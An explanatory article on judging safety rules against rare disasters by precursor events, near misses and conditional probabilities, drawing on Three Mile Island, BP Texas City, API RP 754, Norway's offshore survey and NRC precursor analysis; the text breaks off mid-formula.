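# Judging Safety Rules Against Rare Disasters by Precursor Events and Near Misses

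## Why disaster counts cannot show whether a rule works

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, railways and chemical plants write many of their rules to prevent accidents that almost never happen, such as a reactor meltdown, a collision between two airliners or a toxic cloud over a town. These rules cost money every year, and people eventually want to know whether they work. Counting disasters before and after a rule cannot show this when the disasters are rare, so safety analysts turn to lesser events that can lead to disaster, such as a valve that sticks, a train that passes a red signal or two aircraft that fly too close together. Judging a rule by these events takes several steps, and an evaluator can make a mistake at each one.

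### The chance of a clean decade

Take an accident that a country can expect once in 50 years, and a rule that halves its rate. If accidents occur independently and at a steady rate, their number in any period follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none at all is

$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$

where $\lambda$ is the rate per year and $T$ the number of years. Without the rule, $\lambda$ is 0.02, and the chance of ten years with no accident is $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%. With the rule, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the chance is $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%. A clean decade is the likely outcome either way. Someone who began by giving the rule even odds of working should, after ten clean years, give it about 52.5%. Even if the claim were that the rule abolishes the accident altogether, ten clean years would only lift even odds to 55%.

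An accident in the decade after the rule is not much more informative. The chance of one is 18% if the rule does nothing and 10% if it halves the rate, so an accident shifts the odds against the rule by a factor of a little under two. The country would have to wait 150 years for the chance of seeing no accidents under a useless rule to fall below 5%.

People have drawn confident conclusions from clean records. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated the 1979 partial meltdown of a Pennsylvania reactor, found that the belief that nuclear plants were safe had grown into a conviction after years of operation without harm to the public. Yet the Commission also used a government risk study from 1975 to conclude that an accident of this kind was to be expected within the 400-odd reactor-years that American plants had already run. If the expected number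 of such accidents in that time was exactly one, the chance of having none would still have been $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

Pooling more activity helps only to a limited extent. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) put the world's total at three to five core damage events in roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one in every 2,000 to 5,000. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one such accident every 20 to 50 years on average. An evaluator can get a better estimate of the rate by adding up all the world's reactors, but the total mixes many designs and many countries' rules, so the evaluator cannot isolate the effect of any one rule.

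A single accident does not settle the rate either. William Cottrell directed the Oak Ridge centre behind the first American study of reactor precursors, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* by Minarick and Kukielka (1982). In his preface, he asked whether anyone could say if such an accident, under the conditions of early 1979, came once in 4 years or once in 100. When the observed count is one, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the upper limit is roughly two hundred times the lower.

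### Precursor events, near misses, leading indicators and exposure

A precursor event is an observed event or condition that would have led to disaster had certain further failures occurred. Corcoran's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) gives a rough equation in which the accident equals the precursor, plus whatever would have made things worse, minus whatever held them in check. Some writers also count shifts in an organisation's culture, or events outside the organisation, as precursors. In *A Note on Definitions* (2004), the National Academy of Engineering asked workshop participants to limit the term to events in the accident chain, so that they could discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without treating the organisation itself as one. The narrow sense is also more useful for judging a rule, because events are easier to count than changes in culture.

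A near miss is a precursor event that stopped short of harm at a late stage. One of Corcoran's examples is a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s and injured nobody only because the workers happened to be at lunch. *The fair reward problem* (2019) treats a miss as nearer the more likely the event was to become an accident.

A leading indicator is any measure that analysts expect to change before the disaster rate does. Leading indicators include precursor events and measures of the condition of safeguards, such as the share of emergency pumps that start when tested. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could occur, measured in units such as reactor-years, flights or train-kilometres. A count means little without it, since a rise from thirty red signals passed in one year to forty the next may only reflect more train traffic.

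### Frequency times conditional probability

Precursor events bear on the disaster rate through a simple sum. Sort them into types, and let $f_i$ be the frequency of type $i$ and $p_i$ its conditional probability of disaster, meaning the chance that an event of that type ends in disaster. Then

disaster rate $= \sum_i f_i \, p_i$

*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) builds a formal model of a reactor on the same idea. Initiating events (equipment faults or outside shocks) arrive at random, and the state of the plant's protections at that moment determines which of them become core damage accidents. The sum is correct only if two conditions are met. Each possible disaster must belong to exactly one type, or the analyst counts it twice. The list of types must also be complete, because the sum omits any path to disaster that nobody has thought of.

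An example shows why counting is not enough. Suppose an industry has 20 events of type A a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in disaster, and 2 events of type B, each with a 1 in 200 chance. Each type causes an average of 0.01 disasters a year, so together they cause an average of one every 50 years, as in the earlier example.

| What the rule does | Precursor events a year | Disasters a year | One disaster in |
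|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 0.020 | 50 years |
| Halves the frequency of type A | 12 | 0.015 | 67 years |
| Halves the frequency of type B | 21 | 0.015 | 67 years |
| Halves both conditional probabilities | 22 | 0.010 | 100 years |
| Prevents ten type A events that would have ended harmlessly anyway | 12 | 0.020 | 50 years |

The most effective rule in the table leaves the count unchanged, while a rule with no benefit cuts it by almost half. Two equally valuable rules also have very different effects on the count, because one acts on a common, mild event and the other on a rare, dangerous one.

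The President's Commission found that a valve which stuck open early in the Three Mile Island accident would not have led to core damage if the operators had left the emergency cooling pumps running at full flow. A rule requiring better valves would have made stuck valves less frequent, while better training would have made a stuck valve less likely to ruin a reactor. Counting stuck valves would not have shown the benefit of the training.

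A fall in lapses does not guarantee a proportional fall in accidents, because a good safety rule often works by changing the ratio between them. Corcoran reports, from what he calls anecdotal experience, that each step down in severity, from accidents to near misses to lesser lapses, multiplies the number of events by about ten. If that ratio were fixed, we could infer the fall in accidents from the fall in lapses without estimating conditional probabilities.

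### What regulators collect

American nuclear plants must report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every departure from the terms of their licence and every failure of a safety function. Inspectors work permanently at each site and penalties are heavy, so compliance is "virtually absolute", according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004). Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen all these reports, then calculate how much closer each event that passed the screen brought the plant to core damage.

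Aviation authorities investigate accidents and serious incidents under international rules, and many also require airlines to report less serious events. In the United States, NASA runs a separate program that collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. Airlines also analyse recorded flight data, which can reveal an unstable approach that no pilot reported.

British railway companies log signals passed at danger, broken rails, track obstructions and similar events in a shared national database. The industry's safety body weights the events by their likely contribution to harm. The law also requires companies to report certain dangerous occurrences to the rail regulator.

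Chemical regulators see fewer near misses. The American workplace safety rule for hazardous processes requires a company to investigate any incident that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release, but the company keeps the report in its own files. Public databases in the United States and the European Union mostly cover releases that did real damage.

### Four questions for any evaluation

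Whatever the industry, an evaluator who wants to credit a rule with making disaster less likely has to answer four questions.

1. **Is the event on the path to disaster?** If it is not, a rule can drive the count to zero and leave the danger untouched, as has happened with many stand-in measures in other fields.
2. **Did its true frequency change?** Regulators hold reports, not events. If staff grow afraid to report, or a new sensor catches what people used to miss, the count moves while the events do not.
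3. **Are there enough events to tell?** Precursor events are more common than disasters, but the most informative of them are themselves rare, and a handful a year can double or halve by luck.
4. **Did the rule cause the change?** Equipment improves, traffic rises and falls, and regulators seldom change one thing at a time.

The claim fails if the answer to any one of these questions is "no". With more data, we will eventually be able to answer the question about numbers, but more data won't make an irrelevant event relevant.

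### The relief valves before Three Mile Island

It can be hard to recognize an event as a step toward disaster until afterwards. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened as designed when pressure rose, but then failed to close. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, and the operators thought it was shut. Misled by a high water level in one part of the system, they cut the emergency injection of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and water no longer covered much of the core.

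The President's Commission reported that valves of this kind had stuck open nine times before at plants from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and that the company had not informed its customers. One of these failures, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, closely resembled the later accident. The valve stuck open, the water level misled the operators, and they interfered with the injection pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and an operator closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes according to the Commission, or 25 according to the NRC's *Precursor Description and Data*. The plant filed its report within two weeks. The title on the record mentions a control-system trip and a rise in pressure, but not the valve.

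In another case, a relief valve stuck open at the Beznau reactor in Switzerland in August 1974, and an operator isolated it within minutes. Westinghouse, the American manufacturer, wrote an internal report but did not send it to the regulator, probably because the plant had behaved as expected and no rule required it to, as Denton explained in *Reference by Dr. Pigford to Westinghouse Warning* (1980). The company did not formally tell the NRC until 10 April 1979, thirteen days after the accident in Pennsylvania. By July, Lanning, an investigator at the agency, was calling the incident a precursor event in *Additional Precursor Event* (1979). In September the NRC sent the report to every American reactor operator with a covering letter, Ross's *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (1979).

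Few people had seen these failures as precursors because, Corcoran argues, hardly any reactor engineer would have believed that operators could misread a stuck valve and then reduce the water supply. In the terms of the sum above, engineers knew that the frequency was well above zero but took the conditional probability to be negligible. The licensing categories reflected the same assumption. Neither the relief valve nor the block valve behind it was classed as "safety-related", in each case because the other valve was there.

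A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned his company about the problem in writing 13 months before the accident, and an NRC official and an engineer at another utility had each independently noticed it. But there was no routine for turning such observations into a judgement about risk. The Commission found that the NRC had no systematic method of searching its operating reports for patterns.

An evaluator who tests the method on past accidents already knows which precursors to look for, an advantage that nobody has with a disaster that has yet to happen. A list of precursor events drawn up in 1980 would certainly have included the stuck relief valve, but one drawn up in 1978 would probably have left it out.

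## Choosing indicators that lie on the path to disaster

Before Three Mile Island, few engineers regarded a stuck relief valve as a step toward a meltdown. BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, had instrument data and files recording many events that could lead to an explosion, but executives judged the plant's safety by its personal injury rate.

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that makes a high-octane ingredient of petrol. They overfilled a distillation tower, and liquid escaped through its relief valves into a drum whose stack opened to the air. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people in and around nearby trailers and injuring more than 170.

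### What BP measured at Texas City

Chemical engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which is keeping dangerous material inside its pipes and vessels. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries at the company's request. It found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety. The improvement in these rates gave BP "a false sense of confidence" about the risk of a major accident.

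The federal Chemical Safety Board (CSB) traced how injury rates affected decisions at BP's Texas City refinery in its 2007 report. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, yet BP increased the site's performance bonuses. A vice president said that executives had considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved.

Other measures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of leaks from the refinery's equipment rose 52%, from 399 to 607 a year. If such leaks happen independently, chance would typically change a yearly count of 400 by about 20. By August 2004, the refinery accounted for over 90% of that year's process safety losses across BP's refining business.

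The most informative records concerned the tower and drum themselves. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the tower's level transmitter in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Eight earlier incidents had occurred at the drum and its stack, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. These were precursor events in the narrow sense because, unlike a sprained ankle, they needed only a little more liquid and a spark to become the accident of March 2005.

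Government inspectors relied on injury rates too. Don Holmstrom, who supervised the CSB investigation, said the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) aimed its inspections at workplaces with high injury rates. The Texas City refinery had fatal accidents from 1985 to 2005, but he could identify only one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

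The Baker panel also blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators, meaning measures taken after the fact. Hopkins (2009) objects that the panel sometimes confuses the distinction between leading and lagging indicators with the one between personal and process safety. A few weeks before the explosion, consultants reported that Texas City workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts". The share of drivers wearing seat belts is a leading indicator, but it would have been as useless as the injury rate for judging the tower's safety. Hopkins seems right that BP's main mistake was to measure the wrong hazard.

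Chemical engineers call a near miss a "lagging" indicator because it shows that some safeguard has already failed. But it still comes before the disaster, so it counts as a leading indicator in the broader sense used above for nuclear power and aviation.

### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers believed that small accidents predict large ones. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. These numbers form a triangle when drawn as layers. According to Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, the theory that grew from this claims that less severe incidents outnumber severe ones in a triangular ratio and that both kinds have similar causes. If both claims held for every hazard, a refinery manager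 could judge the risk of an explosion by counting minor injuries.

At Texas City, injury rates fell while leaks rose by 50%, so the ratio between them was not fixed even at one site over a few years.

Taubitz, a former safety director at General Motors, noticed the same thing in the late 1980s. He told Safety+Health in *Examining the foundation* that the exposures that killed the company's workers had nothing to do with those that caused sprains and strains, but that belief in Heinrich's triangle made it hard to persuade senior managers. Howe, another critic in the article, suspects that Heinrich accurately counted bad data. Moore noted in *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) that researchers have been unable to replicate Heinrich's work.

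A proper test needs records from many workplaces. Yorio and Moore combined federal records on 27,446 American mining establishments from 2000 to 2012, and related the probability of a death at a site to its earlier near misses and lesser injuries. They also examined whether the result depends on how incidents are sorted by severity. This matters because moving the line between "minor" and "serious" changes the shape of any safety triangle.

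Even a strong association in such data would not justify BP's use of injury rates. Most of the sites were sand and gravel mines, according to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, an interview with the study's lead author. A badly run mine may have more sprains and more deaths than a well-run one, but sprains may still not help predict whether a refinery will explode.

A weaker version of the triangle, limited to events on the same path to disaster, is more plausible. For example, a fairly steady share of tower overfills probably leads to explosions, as long as the later safeguards stay the same. So an evaluator should sort events by path before counting them.

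### The four tiers of Recommended Practice 754

After the explosion, the CSB asked the main refinery workers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to develop better indicators. Gomez (2012) explained in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* that BP and the rest of the industry had lacked effective ones. The API published its standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in April 2010 and a third edition in 2021. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, with the most serious events at the top.

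| Tier | What counts | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences: a death, an injury that keeps a worker off work, a member of the public in hospital, an official evacuation, or at least $100,000 of fire or explosion damage. A release above the higher quantity threshold also counts. | The public |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences, such as a recordable injury or at least $2,500 of fire or explosion damage, or one above the lower quantity threshold. | The public |
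| 3 | A challenge to the safety systems, such as running equipment outside its safe limits, an emergency shutdown, or an inspection that finds a pipe wall too thin. | The plant |
| 4 | The state of operating discipline and management, such as overdue inspections, training or repairs. | The plant |

The quantity thresholds depend on how dangerous the material is and apply to the amount released within any one hour. For a flammable gas released outdoors, the threshold is 500 kg for Tier 1 and 50 kg for Tier 2. For the most poisonous gases, the thresholds are 5 kg and 0.5 kg. Thresholds are lower indoors, where people are closer to the release and have fewer ways out (API, *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events*, 2022).

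The guide defines a release as any unplanned or uncontrolled escape of material, even steam or nitrogen, from the equipment meant to hold it. The opening of a relief valve also counts, but it enters Tier 1 or 2 only if it meets the criteria for harm or quantity. The guide excludes slips, trips and falls unless they happen during a release or the response to one.

In this scheme, the releases from the drum at Texas City would belong in Tier 1 or 2 if they were large enough or did enough harm. Startups with too much liquid in the tower would belong in Tier 3, and unfinished safety repairs in Tier 4. The general injury rate, which BP's executives watched most closely, would not fall in any tier.

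To compare plants of different sizes, the standard divides the count by hours worked:

Tier 1 rate $= \dfrac{\text{Tier 1 events}}{\text{hours worked}} \times 200{,}000$

Two hundred thousand hours is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. The measure includes contractors' hours and incidents, which earlier measures had generally left out, as the CSB noted in ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators*.

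Hours worked are a natural denominator for injury rates, but less so for release rates. Suppose a refinery has four Tier 1 events in 2 million hours, a rate of 0.4 per 200,000 hours. The next year it has four again, but contractors work an extra million hours on a maintenance overhaul. The rate falls to 0.27, although the plant has leaked just as often. For an overfilled tower, the number of startups would be a better measure of exposure, because this tower tended to overfill during startup.

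The third edition also requires companies to weight Tier 1 events by severity, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*. The weights mainly reflect the harm done, such as injuries and the cost of a fire. A large gas cloud that happens not to ignite therefore scores well below an identical cloud that does, although the plant's safeguards failed equally badly in both cases.

Tier 3 events would be the most useful for judging a rule, because they are more numerous than releases and still lie on the path to one. But they are hard for an outside evaluator to use, because the API intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use and plants choose many of these indicators themselves. To use them across an industry, a regulator would have to set common definitions and require companies to report.

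### Two indicators for each safeguard

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from the safeguards instead. Its *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) is a guide for managers at chemical plants and other major hazard sites. Managers choose one leading and one lagging indicator for each system that controls a serious risk. The guide's term for this is "dual assurance". HSSE World's *Introduction to process safety indicators* reprints the passage that uses the term.

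To find the lagging indicator, managers ask what the system should achieve, and count the times it does not. To find the leading one, they ask which tasks staff must carry out for the system to work, and check whether they are doing them. We can apply the method to Texas City with what the CSB found:

| Safeguard | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator | What the CSB found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the tower's liquid at a safe level | Share of level instruments checked before startup | Startups with liquid above the transmitter's range | Staff had not completed the checks; over three-quarters of startups exceeded the range |
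| Sending vented vapour somewhere safe | Share of open drums replaced by flares, which burn the vapour | Releases from the drum | BP had not replaced the drum, despite its own policy; eight earlier incidents |
| Learning from incidents | Share of follow-up actions completed | Repeats of the same incident | 33% completed at the end of 2004; the overfilling recurred |

The pairing is useful because the two indicators can give conflicting results. If a plant tests every level alarm on time and its towers still overfill, either the tests are poor or something other than the alarms controls the level. If nobody tests the alarms and no tower overfills, the plant may have been lucky so far. An evaluator with only one indicator would miss both possibilities.

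The pair of indicators still covers only the safeguards that somebody thought to list. Staff at Texas City had dismissed the overfilling of this tower as not credible, so managers there might not have set any indicators for it.

### Norway's weighted count

Norway counts precursor events across its offshore oil and gas industry. Major accidents in the industry killed more than 170 people between 1970 and 1985, including 123 when the *Alexander L. Kielland* platform capsized in 1980. The safety regulator, Havtil, now publishes an annual survey of the industry's risk level, RNNP, which covers gas leaks, loss of well control, structural damage and other events that could lead to a major accident.

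In 2025 the survey recorded 34 near misses with major accident potential, not counting helicopters. There were five unignited leaks, all between 0.1 and 1 kg per second, and 15 well-control incidents, one of them serious. The yearly number of near misses has been stable since 2013.

Havtil also calculates a total indicator that weights incidents by their potential to kill. It fell between 2024 and 2025 and has improved over the long term, although the plain count has hardly moved. For example, with invented weights of 1 for a minor incident and 20 for a serious one, a year with 30 minor and 4 serious incidents would score 110. A year with 33 minor and 1 serious would score 53, less than half as much, even though both years had 34 incidents.

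This is again the sum of frequencies and conditional probabilities, with deaths as the outcome, but the weights come from analysts' models. If a new rule gave crews better shelters, each leak would become less deadly, but the indicator would not reflect this until somebody revised the weight for leaks. Analysts can also change the trend by revising weights after seeing the data, so an evaluator should calculate it with both the old and new weights.

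Whether a gas leak counts as an event depends on the definition used. The Norwegian survey counts leaks by their rate, while the API counts them by the amount released in an hour. A leak of 0.05 kg per second that continues for an hour releases 180 kg, which is enough for the API's Tier 2, but it is too slow to appear in the Norwegian figures. A leak of 0.2 kg per second that lasts three minutes appears in the Norwegian figures, but it releases only 36 kg, which is too little for Tier 2. Both definitions are reasonable, because a fast leak can build up an explosive cloud before anyone reacts, while a slow one leaves more time for a spark to ignite the gas.

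### Do small releases predict large ones?

It is hard to find good evidence on whether plants with more Tier 2 and Tier 3 events go on to have more major releases. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, says that lagging process safety measures will not necessarily predict future accidents and that leading ones are "not predictive of the future" either. It still recommends tracking both because they show a plant's present condition.

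A test could follow the design of the mining study. Researchers would collect several years of events from many refineries, then check whether a plant's lower-tier rate in one year predicts its Tier 1 rate in the next, after allowing for size and type of equipment. Disasters are too rare to use as the outcome, so the study would have to use Tier 1 events instead, and it would not show whether a 500 kg leak predicts an explosion.

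Even if small and large leaks are strongly correlated across plants, poor maintenance could be causing both. Small leaks would then help an insurer decide which plants to avoid, but a rule that made plants fix only the small leaks might do nothing about the large ones. Better evidence would come from checking whether large leaks become less frequent at a plant after small ones do. An evaluator would still have to rule out a new manager or budget that improved everything at once.

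### The American chemical accident rule

The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program requires facilities with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to plan against releases and to report accidents from the previous five years that caused serious harm. These reports make the program an obvious candidate for evaluation by accident data. But published evaluations showing that it reduced accidents are also hard to find, and its recent history helps explain why.

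EPA tightened its Risk Management Program rule in 2017, then paused key provisions, many of which never took effect. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that the first Trump administration rescinded or modified many of the measures in 2019, and that the Biden administration restored and expanded many of them in 2024. On 24 February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed further changes in 14 areas, including the provisions on analysing safer technologies. By August the comment period had closed and a final rule was expected later in the year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations* (2026).

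An evaluator who treated these many reversals as a natural experiment and compared accidents before and after 2017 would largely be testing provisions that no plant had to follow. The relevant date is when each plant changed its equipment or practices. Some plants may have done so early, and others may have made no changes because they expected another reversal.

The data also omit near misses, which covered facilities do not report. Facilities outside the program report nothing to it, so an evaluator would need another source of data for a comparison group.

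### A test from medical statistics

Medical researchers have long judged some treatments by a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome they care about. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. Although the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, they did not prevent death.

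In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must satisfy. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must be related to the outcome. The hardest condition is that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate. For a safety rule, let $Z$ be 1 if the rule is in force and 0 if not, $S$ the indicator and $D$ the disaster. Then

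$P(D \mid S, Z) = P(D \mid S)$

In words, once we know the indicator, knowing whether the rule is in force tells us nothing more about the chance of disaster.

The condition becomes more concrete if we return to the earlier sum. Keep $f$ and $p$ for the event we count, and let $u$ be the rate of disasters that arrive by all other paths. Then

disaster rate $= f p + u$

Prentice's condition holds if the rule changes $f$ but not $p$ or $u$. The disaster rate then falls by $p$ times the fall in $f$.

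Suppose that an industry overfills 40 tanks a year, that each overfill has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster, and that other paths add 0.01 disasters a year. After a new rule takes effect, the recorded number of overfills halves.

| What happened | Recorded overfills | Disasters a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40 | 0.03 |
| Overfills halve and nothing else changes | 20 | 0.02 |
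| Overfills halve, but staff neglect pipe inspections and the risk from other paths doubles | 20 | 0.03 |
| Overfills halve, but operators come to rely on automatic cut-offs and each remaining overfill is twice as dangerous | 20 | 0.03 |
| Plants stop recording half of their overfills | 20 | 0.03 |

The industry has become safer in only the first of the four cases after the rule, but the recorded count is the same in all four.

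In the second case, the rule has an effect that bypasses the indicator. An indicator such as the injury rate at Texas City fails more completely, because its $p$ is zero and the whole risk of an explosion is in $u$. In the third case, the link between event and disaster changes. The change can also be helpful, as when trains pass as many red signals as before but an automatic brake stops them sooner. In the last case, only the records of the events change.

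Checking the main condition of Prentice's test from data requires comparing disaster rates with and without the rule at the same level of the indicator. Medical researchers can do this when enough patients have died in their trials, but a chemical regulator has almost no disasters to compare. An evaluator of a chemical safety rule therefore has to argue from engineering that $p$ and $u$ stayed the same, and the strength of that argument depends on how well the plant is understood.

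The condition is also stricter than many evaluations need. If engineers can show that a rule could not have made $p$ or $u$ worse, a real fall in $f$ gives a minimum for the rule's benefit. That claim about $p$ and $u$ is often easier to defend than a claim that nothing else changed.

### When firms manage the number

Companies have more reason to lower a count once pay or penalties depend on it. Texas City aimed to complete 90% of its process safety actions on time. It achieved 95% in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible told the CSB that the rate had dropped since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the bonus had led staff to complete more actions on time or to record unfinished ones as complete.

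Staff at the refinery had a habit of ticking boxes. They ticked off the analysis of where to put the trailers without seriously analysing the hazard, and they ticked off critical startup steps that nobody had carried out. Indicators built from these forms would have shown no problem on the morning of the explosion. Eight days earlier, the refinery had warned in its own safety plan that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

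Combining figures as they move up a company can also hide one plant's poor results in a good average, even if no one falsifies anything. The Baker panel found that BP combined its data in this way, so reports to the head of the refining business no longer showed each refinery separately.

Definitions also leave some room for choice. Under API's guide, a tanker that waits on site because all the unloading bays are busy is still part of transport, which the standard excludes. If it waits because the plant's tanks are full, it counts as storage, and a leak from it belongs in the figures. A manager who wants a lower count has an incentive to attribute the delay to busy bays, so an auditor would have to check how plants apply the rule.

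Automatic records are harder to manipulate. No operator reported the high liquid levels at Texas City, but the plant's computer had stored them, and investigators could recover data from five years of startups. A regulator can ask for such logs and compare them with what the company reported. The logs can still mislead if a plant changes an alarm limit or leaves a broken sensor in place, so the regulator also needs to know when limits were changed and sensors failed.

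### A checklist for accepting an indicator

An evaluator can put these questions to any proposed indicator, preferably before seeing whether its count has risen or fallen.

1. **What else must go wrong before this event becomes a disaster?** Name the further failures in order. If nobody can, reject the indicator, however closely it has tracked accidents in the past.
2. **How much of the risk takes this path?** An indicator that covers a tenth of the risk can support a claim about that tenth.
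3. **Could the rule make each remaining event more or less dangerous?** If so, estimate the conditional probability separately before and after the rule.
4. **Could the rule raise the risk on another path?** Look for work that staff dropped to comply with it, and for new equipment that can fail in new ways.
5. **Does the denominator measure opportunities for the event?** For an overfilled tower, use startups instead of hours worked.
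6. **Who decides whether an event counts, and what do they gain from a low number?** If the company decides and gains, have an outsider recheck a sample, including events that the company left out.
7. **Is there a second record that the same people cannot easily change?** Instrument logs, repair invoices and hospital admissions are possible sources. If the two records diverge after the rule, find out why before giving the rule any credit.

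## Turning an event into a probability of disaster

After identifying the further failures that would have turned an event into a disaster, an evaluator estimates how likely they were. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program does this for American reactors.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 identified ways a reactor might melt down and estimated how likely each was. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 recommended that the NRC use the same methods to analyse real precursors as they occurred. The agency set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to Sattison. For the first study, analysts examined about 19,400 reports from the previous decade and identified 169 precursors.

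### Screening the reports

The program starts with the event reports that plants must file by law. Staff at a contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory, check each one against a list of criteria in the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020). They keep a report for further analysis if the reactor tripped (shut down suddenly) and something else went wrong, if the plant lost outside power or cooling water, or if a safety system could not have worked. They also keep it if they judge from experience that the event could have led to core damage. About 85% of reports meet none of the criteria and are dropped.

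An NRC analyst then reviews the remaining reports and can often dismiss one without a full calculation. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists many such cases. At the Dresden plant, workers found air in the piping of an emergency cooling system, but engineers later showed that the system would still have worked. At Watts Bar, an operator closed the wrong valve in one half of a cooling system while the other half was out for maintenance, so neither half was available for four minutes.

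Inspectors rated the Watts Bar mistake as having very low safety significance, and a pipe is unlikely to break in any given four minutes. But someone evaluating a rule on operator training might take the mistake more seriously, because the operator could have taken an hour to notice it.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the risk of the remaining events. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that path.

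Suppose that an imaginary reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid. It has two diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can take over, and if that fails too, the crew can still try to restore power before the core overheats. All the numbers here are invented:

- Diesel A fails 2% of the time, and so does diesel B.
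- If A has failed, B fails 10% of the time, because bad fuel or a faulty repair may have affected both.
- The steam pump fails 5% of the time.
- The crew fails to restore power in time in 10% of cases.

| Path after losing the grid | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel A works | 0.98 | 0.98 | Safe |
| A fails, B works | 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.018 | Safe |
| Both diesels fail, steam pump works | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0019 | Safe |
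| Diesels and pump fail, crew restores power | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.00009 | Safe |
| Everything fails | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

The chance that losing the grid leads to core damage at this plant is therefore 10 in a million.

The 2% for each diesel would come from a fault tree, which traces the failure of a safeguard back to failures of its parts. A generator can fail to deliver power because the engine does not start, because its cooling fails, or because a circuit breaker does not close. At the Catawba plant in 1996, a storm cut the outside power and a diesel started, but its breaker did not close, and operators needed 2 hours and 25 minutes to close it.

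The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about shared causes. If the two diesels failed independently, the chance of core damage would be only 2 in a million. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, assume that between 2% and 20% of failures within a safety system have a common cause, a tenfold range.

Real models are far larger. The model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland contains 309 event trees and 21,730 basic events, such as component failures and human errors (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*). The NRC maintains its own models of American plants, so it does not have to rely on the owners' calculations.

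### Scoring an initiating event

If an initiating event has occurred, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP:

CCDP $= P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{initiating event and observed failures})$

The analyst changes the model to match the event. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, or a lower one if the crew might have repaired it in time. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes this probability as the likelihood of non-recovery. Equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability, because it might have failed on another day.

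If the imaginary plant loses the grid and everything works, the CCDP is the same 10 in a million as before. If diesel A fails to start during the outage, the analyst replaces its 0.02 with 1, and the CCDP becomes

$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.0005$

or 500 in a million. If A was merely out for planned maintenance, nobody has reason to suspect a fault in B, whose failure probability is again 2%. The CCDP is then 100 in a million. So the analyst needs to know why the generator was unavailable as well as the fact that it was.

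### Scoring broken equipment

More often, a plant discovers that a piece of safety equipment would not have worked, although nothing happened to require it. The analyst then calculates the increase in core damage probability, or ΔCDP, over the time when the equipment was unavailable. For a single type of initiating event,

ΔCDP $= f \times t \times (C_1 - C_0)$

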